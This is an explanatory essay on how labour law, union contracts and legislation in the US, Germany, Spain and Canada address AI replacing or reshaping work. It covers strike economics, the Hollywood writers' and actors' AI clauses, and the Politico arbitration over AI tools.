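American labour law does not protect the right of supervisors, managers or independent contractors to organise. A supervisor is anybody who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees, so a senior engineer who hands out work to two juniors may count as one. Directing a team of AI agents should not make a programmer a supervisor, because the definition refers to other employees. Managers help to set the employer's policy. In 1980 the Supreme Court classed the professors at Yeshiva University as managers because they largely ran its academic affairs.

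Freelance translators and illustrators are usually independent contractors, so an agreement among them on a minimum price may be illegal price-fixing under competition law. Screenwriters also move from project to project, but the studios hire them as employees, which allows them to bargain together.

Where a union exists, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions. It is less clear whether the employer must also bargain over replacing people with machines. In 1964 the Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer, Fibreboard, should have bargained before it gave its maintenance workers' jobs to a contractor whose staff did the same work in the same plant. In 1981 the Court ruled that a cleaning company, First National Maintenance, did not have to bargain over its decision to give up a client, only over the effects, such as severance pay for the staff it dismissed. The Court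 added that it was expressing no view on automation.

A union could argue that a chatbot answering the same calls is like Fibreboard's contractor. An employer could reply that switching to AI changes the direction of the business, as dropping a client does. Neither side can be sure of winning, and many contracts settle the question in advance by leaving the choice of technology to management.

An employer has to negotiate with a union in good faith but does not have to agree to its terms. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually impose its final offer. The 95 per cent of computer and mathematical staff without a union contract have nobody to bargain for them.

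### Works councils, sector agreements and Spain's rule on algorithms

German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five staff, whether or not they belong to a union. The employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees, and must tell it about plans to use AI. When a larger firm plans a reorganisation that will harm many of its staff, the council can force the firm to pay compensation but cannot block the reorganisation. German law therefore also treats a decision separately from its effects, but it gives workers much stronger rights over the effects. Only unions, not works councils, can call strikes.

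The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that such rights encourage firms to use AI to complement their employees' skills rather than replace them. Its example is Deutsche Telekom, a large company with a long history of strong unions, so the case shows that this outcome is possible but not that it is typical.

American employers could not simply copy the German system, because the law bans them from funding worker organisations. The ban exists to prevent "company unions", which employers once created to keep real unions out.

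If one publisher promises not to use AI for copy-editing, a rival that made no such promise can undercut it. A sector-wide agreement that binds every publisher in the country stops domestic rivals from doing this, but not publishers abroad.

Since 2021, companies in Spain have had to tell worker representatives about the algorithms and AI systems that influence decisions on working conditions, hiring and job retention, including the rules and instructions behind those systems. This duty grew out of a dispute over food-delivery riders but applies to all kinds of companies.

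The Spanish rule gives representatives no veto and helps only where workers have elected some. It is also better suited to algorithms that manage people than to models that do their work. A bank that uses software to rank its staff for redundancy has to explain the software. The duty probably does not apply if the bank uses a model to draft the reports those staff used to write, even though the model may eliminate more of their jobs.

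### Whether a strike can still stop the work

A substitute can weaken a strike without being as good as the strikers. Suppose 100 people produce work that brings their employer $500,000 a week, and their pay costs $200,000. During a strike the employer loses the revenue but saves the pay, so it loses $300,000 a week. If a model, or contractors abroad, can keep 60 per cent of the revenue coming in for $20,000 a week, the employer loses $200,000 of revenue, saves $200,000 in pay and spends $20,000 on the substitute, so it loses only $20,000 a week. The substitute cuts the employer's loss by more than nine-tenths, while the strikers still lose $200,000 a week in pay.

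Software can also keep running for some time without the people who maintain it. In November 2024 about 600 software engineers and other technical staff at the *New York Times* went on strike the day before the presidential election. The website kept working on election night, and the strikers returned to work a week later, still without a contract. The union and the company agreed on one the following month.

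Some employers have already considered AI as a way to get through a strike. When graduate workers at Boston University stopped teaching in 2024, a dean's email suggested generative AI as one way for professors to give feedback on assignments. The university then said it did not believe AI could replace its teaching assistants. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 142 documents about union campaigns at Boston University, Amazon and Starbucks. In all three, it found employers using digital technology for "scabbing", union slang for doing strikers' work. Reiber had helped to organise the Boston union, and the team did not seek out the employers' side, so the study shows that the tactic exists but not how well it works.

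Strikes remain strongest where customers want the work immediately and will not accept mistakes, as at a news agency, whose clients publish its reports within minutes. Reuters journalists voted overwhelmingly in November 2026 to authorise a strike over pay and AI. It would have been their first open-ended stoppage since 1980, according to Culpepper (2026), in *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages*. On 7 December Lindsay (2026), in *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*, reported a tentative deal on pay that also included limits on AI. The threat probably helped, although the two sides had been negotiating for a year and might have settled anyway.

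Film studios can hold out longer against a strike than a news agency can, because they have finished work to release. Hollywood's writers had to strike for 148 days in 2023, and its actors for 118.

Employers usually own the work their staff have produced, and AI makes that archive more useful during a strike. A publisher can have a model rewrite old articles, and a studio that holds an actor's digital replica could put it in new scenes. The actors' union's 2026 contract bars producers from using a replica during a strike if the use requires the performer's consent and the performer could have refused to work. Strikes normally begin after a contract expires, so this protection may depend on which terms remain in force after the contract ends in June 2030.

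A union also cannot win money that the employer does not have. Pearce argues that media companies are losing out to much larger technology companies, which are not part of the bargaining. If a strike closes a local newspaper for a month, some of its readers will get their news from a chatbot and may not come back.

### The Hollywood writers' contracts

*Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Writers Guild of America, sets out the terms the writers won in 2023. AI does not count as a writer, and text it generates does not count as literary material. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay, it cannot pay only the lower rewrite fee, because the contract treats that person as the first writer. Studios must disclose when material they give writers comes from AI. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it.

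These terms do not ban AI drafts, but they remove much of the saving from using them. They resemble the printers' claim to the linotype, since the work remains the writer's whatever machine helps to produce it. Like the linotype rule, they help only people who are hired, and they do not clearly prevent a studio from generating a script and hiring no writer. Copyright gives studios another reason to employ a writer, because the US Copyright Office does not register work that AI produced without human authorship.

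The contract also has staffing rules, which protect jobs more directly. Many television series must employ two writers during production besides the showrunner, the writer in charge. The 2026 contract extends this requirement to more streaming and pay-television series.

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the studios did not settle whether studios could use scripts to train AI, and the Guild only reserved the right to argue that this was illegal. Under the WGA contract that took effect in May 2026, a studio must notify the Guild if it licenses scripts, or the films and programmes based on them, for training a commercial AI system. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the studio does not have to agree to a payment. The clause concerns licences, so it may not cover a studio that trains its own model.

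In 2026 the writers were more concerned about their health fund than about AI. The fund was running short, partly because there were fewer jobs. According to the WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, the Guild accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one to secure more money for the fund, including $280 million in new contributions from the companies. The AI terms will therefore stay the same until May 2030, however much the models improve.

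### The actors' contracts

The 2023 contract of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, distinguishes between two kinds of digital replica of a performer, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). An "employment-based" replica comes from the performer's work on a production. An "independently created" one comes from elsewhere, such as a replica that the performer already had. Producers needed consent for either kind, but the performer had to negotiate the pay for an independently created one.

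The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes several gaps that the new contract closed. Producers must now pay at least a day performer's rate to use an independently created replica, plus residuals, which are payments for repeat showings. They must follow the same rules whether they build a replica from existing footage or from a scan of the performer. From July 2027 they will also need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language.

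"Synthetics" are AI-generated characters, the best known being Tilly Norwood, that look like real people but do not copy any particular person. Producers agreed that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or programme. Before using one, they must notify the union and bargain. If they break these terms, an arbitrator can award damages greater than the pay a human actor would have received.

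The union had wanted a simpler rule, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", under which a producer using a synthetic performer would have paid the union what an actor would have earned. If an actor cost $1,000 a day and a synthetic $100, the synthetic would have cost the producer $1,100, so using one would not have saved money. Studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*) that the idea was unacceptable because studios were not yet using synthetics.

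The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks this uncertainty will deter producers, as will a bargaining process that he expects to take about a month. That is plausible for a single role in an expensive film, but less convincing for a studio that wants to use synthetics regularly and can afford to test the phrase in arbitration.

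The clause also protects human performance rather than the number of performers. A digital replica can count as human performance, so a producer could respect the principle by reusing one consenting actor's likeness where it might have hired other actors.

In the 1890s the Flint Glass Workers tried to eliminate the savings from a new bottle machine, and manufacturers responded by licensing it to non-union factories. The actors are better placed because the major studios bargain together, which prevents one of them from undercutting the rest, though companies outside the agreement still can. The full contract also excludes some of the studios' own work, such as "vertical" dramas made for phones, for which rates are negotiable. If the studios start making many of these and the two sides cannot agree on terms, the union may only publish advice to performers.

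Actors ratified the 2023 contract with 78 per cent of the vote after a long strike. They ratified the 2026 contract without a strike, with 91.4 per cent of the vote, according to Screen Daily.

### Newsroom contracts and the Politico ruling

The clearest example of an AI clause that a union has enforced is in the 2024 contract for journalists at the news company Politico. It requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect the journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must follow the newsroom's ethical standards and have human oversight.

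NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes two AI products that led to a dispute between Politico and its journalists' union. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage, with factual errors and no human editing. The other generated 500-word policy reports for subscribers, citing the journalists' articles, without editorial review. The union filed grievances in August 2024. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract, and in 2026 the company agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries.

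The union waited 15 months for a ruling and longer for a remedy, a long time when models improve so quickly. The ruling also depended partly on the quality of the output, since the arbitrator wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human accuracy. An employer could probably introduce a better tool if it gave notice, bargained and had an editor check the output.

The clause does not guarantee anyone a job. In December 2025, the union said it represented more than 270 journalists at Politico and its sister publication. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) gives the number as more than 225. It does not explain the drop, which may have nothing to do with AI.

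Other newsroom unions are asking for job protection. The *Seattle Times* has agreed that AI will not interview sources or write stories (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*). The union says this leaves out copy editors and photographers, and in September 2026 it picketed for a promise that AI would not replace any newsroom job. Newspaper printers got a similar promise in 1974, but their employers wanted to buy them out, whereas the *Seattle Times* journalists want to keep doing their work.

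A ban on using AI to write stories may not prevent its use to rewrite them. The newspaper group McClatchy uses a tool built on Claude to repackage its journalists' articles for other audiences. *AI, meet CBA* (Phillips) quotes an account of a Tacoma reporter who found a colleague's article republished without the colleague's style or byline. Few people negotiating contracts before 2023 would have anticipated this.

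### Call centres and the turn to legislation

Call-centre staff are easier to replace than most journalists, both by AI and by workers abroad, and some of them bargain alongside people who are much harder to replace. In November 2026 about 3,000 members of the United Steelworkers ratified a contract with the Canadian telephone company TELUS. They include call-centre and technical support staff as well as technicians who maintain the mobile network, according to *3,000 United Steelworkers members reach new contract with TELUS* (St. Pierre, 2026). A company cannot send a technician's work overseas, so a joint strike would harm it more than a strike by the call centre alone.

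The contract raises pay by 12.25 per cent by the end of 2031, or about 2.5 per cent a year. It also strengthens protections when the company redeploys work and includes commitments on possibly bringing work back to Canada. These protections and commitments deal with where the work is done and may do little if an AI model takes it over.

The Communications Workers of America (CWA), the union that many telephone operators once joined, is also seeking laws to protect call-centre workers. The America's Work Force Union Podcast episode *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep* discusses a federal bill that would deny grants and loans to companies that move call-centre jobs abroad. Texas, Louisiana and New York have passed similar laws. In 2026, California's governor signed several CWA-backed bills against intrusive surveillance and replacement by AI. Laws also cover people without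 a union, but a union cannot enforce them as directly as its own contract.

### Stronger unions, other institutions or fewer restrictions

The Economic Policy Institute wants to make it easier to join a union and bargain. In the institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026), Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that unions let them turn that knowledge into protections. They support the PRO Act, which passed the House of Representatives in 2020 and 2021 but not the Senate. It would narrow the definition of a supervisor, treat more contractors as employees and stop employers from permanently replacing strikers.

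The first two changes would help many knowledge workers. But the bill would not settle whether employers must bargain over a decision to automate, and a ban on hiring permanent replacements might not cover replacement by an AI model. The bill's supporters therefore also need contract clauses or separate laws on AI.

Marty Manley, a former union organiser and assistant labor secretary, doubts that traditional unions can do much. Writing for American Compass, a conservative think tank, he points out that private-sector unions organise only 40,000 to 90,000 new workers a year, in a workforce of about 135 million. Even at the higher rate, and with no losses, it would take 15 years to raise union density by one percentage point. He adds that unions can usually bargain with only one company at a time, and that company fears being undercut if it accepts limits on technology.

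Manley prefers works councils, worker representatives on company boards, and wage boards that set standards for a whole sector. He cites studies finding that board representatives raised investment but did not change pay, output or layoffs. This suggests that board representatives do little harm to a business but would also do little to protect pay.

Manley treats Hollywood as an exception because its contracts cover the leading companies in the industry. That supports his point about bargaining with one company at a time, but it also shows that a traditional union can do a lot where it covers a whole sector. His position is closer to Poydock and Sanders's than it appears, since they also think current law leaves most workers without a say.

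Unions have different interests in AI. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that the building trades are already gaining from the construction of data centres, while other unions concentrate on protecting their members. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, which organised Boston's telephone operators in 1912, now has members who wire data centres. Parker's argument about union leaders implies that an electricians' union will welcome data centres and a journalists' union will worry about them. A federation such as the AFL-CIO, which includes both kinds of union, can more easily agree on training and consultation than on slowing AI down.

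Employers' groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce, which opposes the PRO Act, warn that stronger union rights and tighter rules would raise costs, discourage investment and so lead to job losses. Some pro-union politicians partly share this concern. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to limit automated decisions about discipline and dismissal, partly because it would have burdened companies using harmless tools.

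The closure of the *Long Island Star-Journal*, whose printers refused to let it automate, gives this warning some support. But the cost depends heavily on the kind of restriction. Suppose a tool would save a company $1 million a year for five years. A 60-day notice period would cost the company about $164,000, or 3 per cent of the total saving, while a ban would cost it the full $5 million. The danger to jobs is greatest when a ban binds one company but its rivals can still use the tool.
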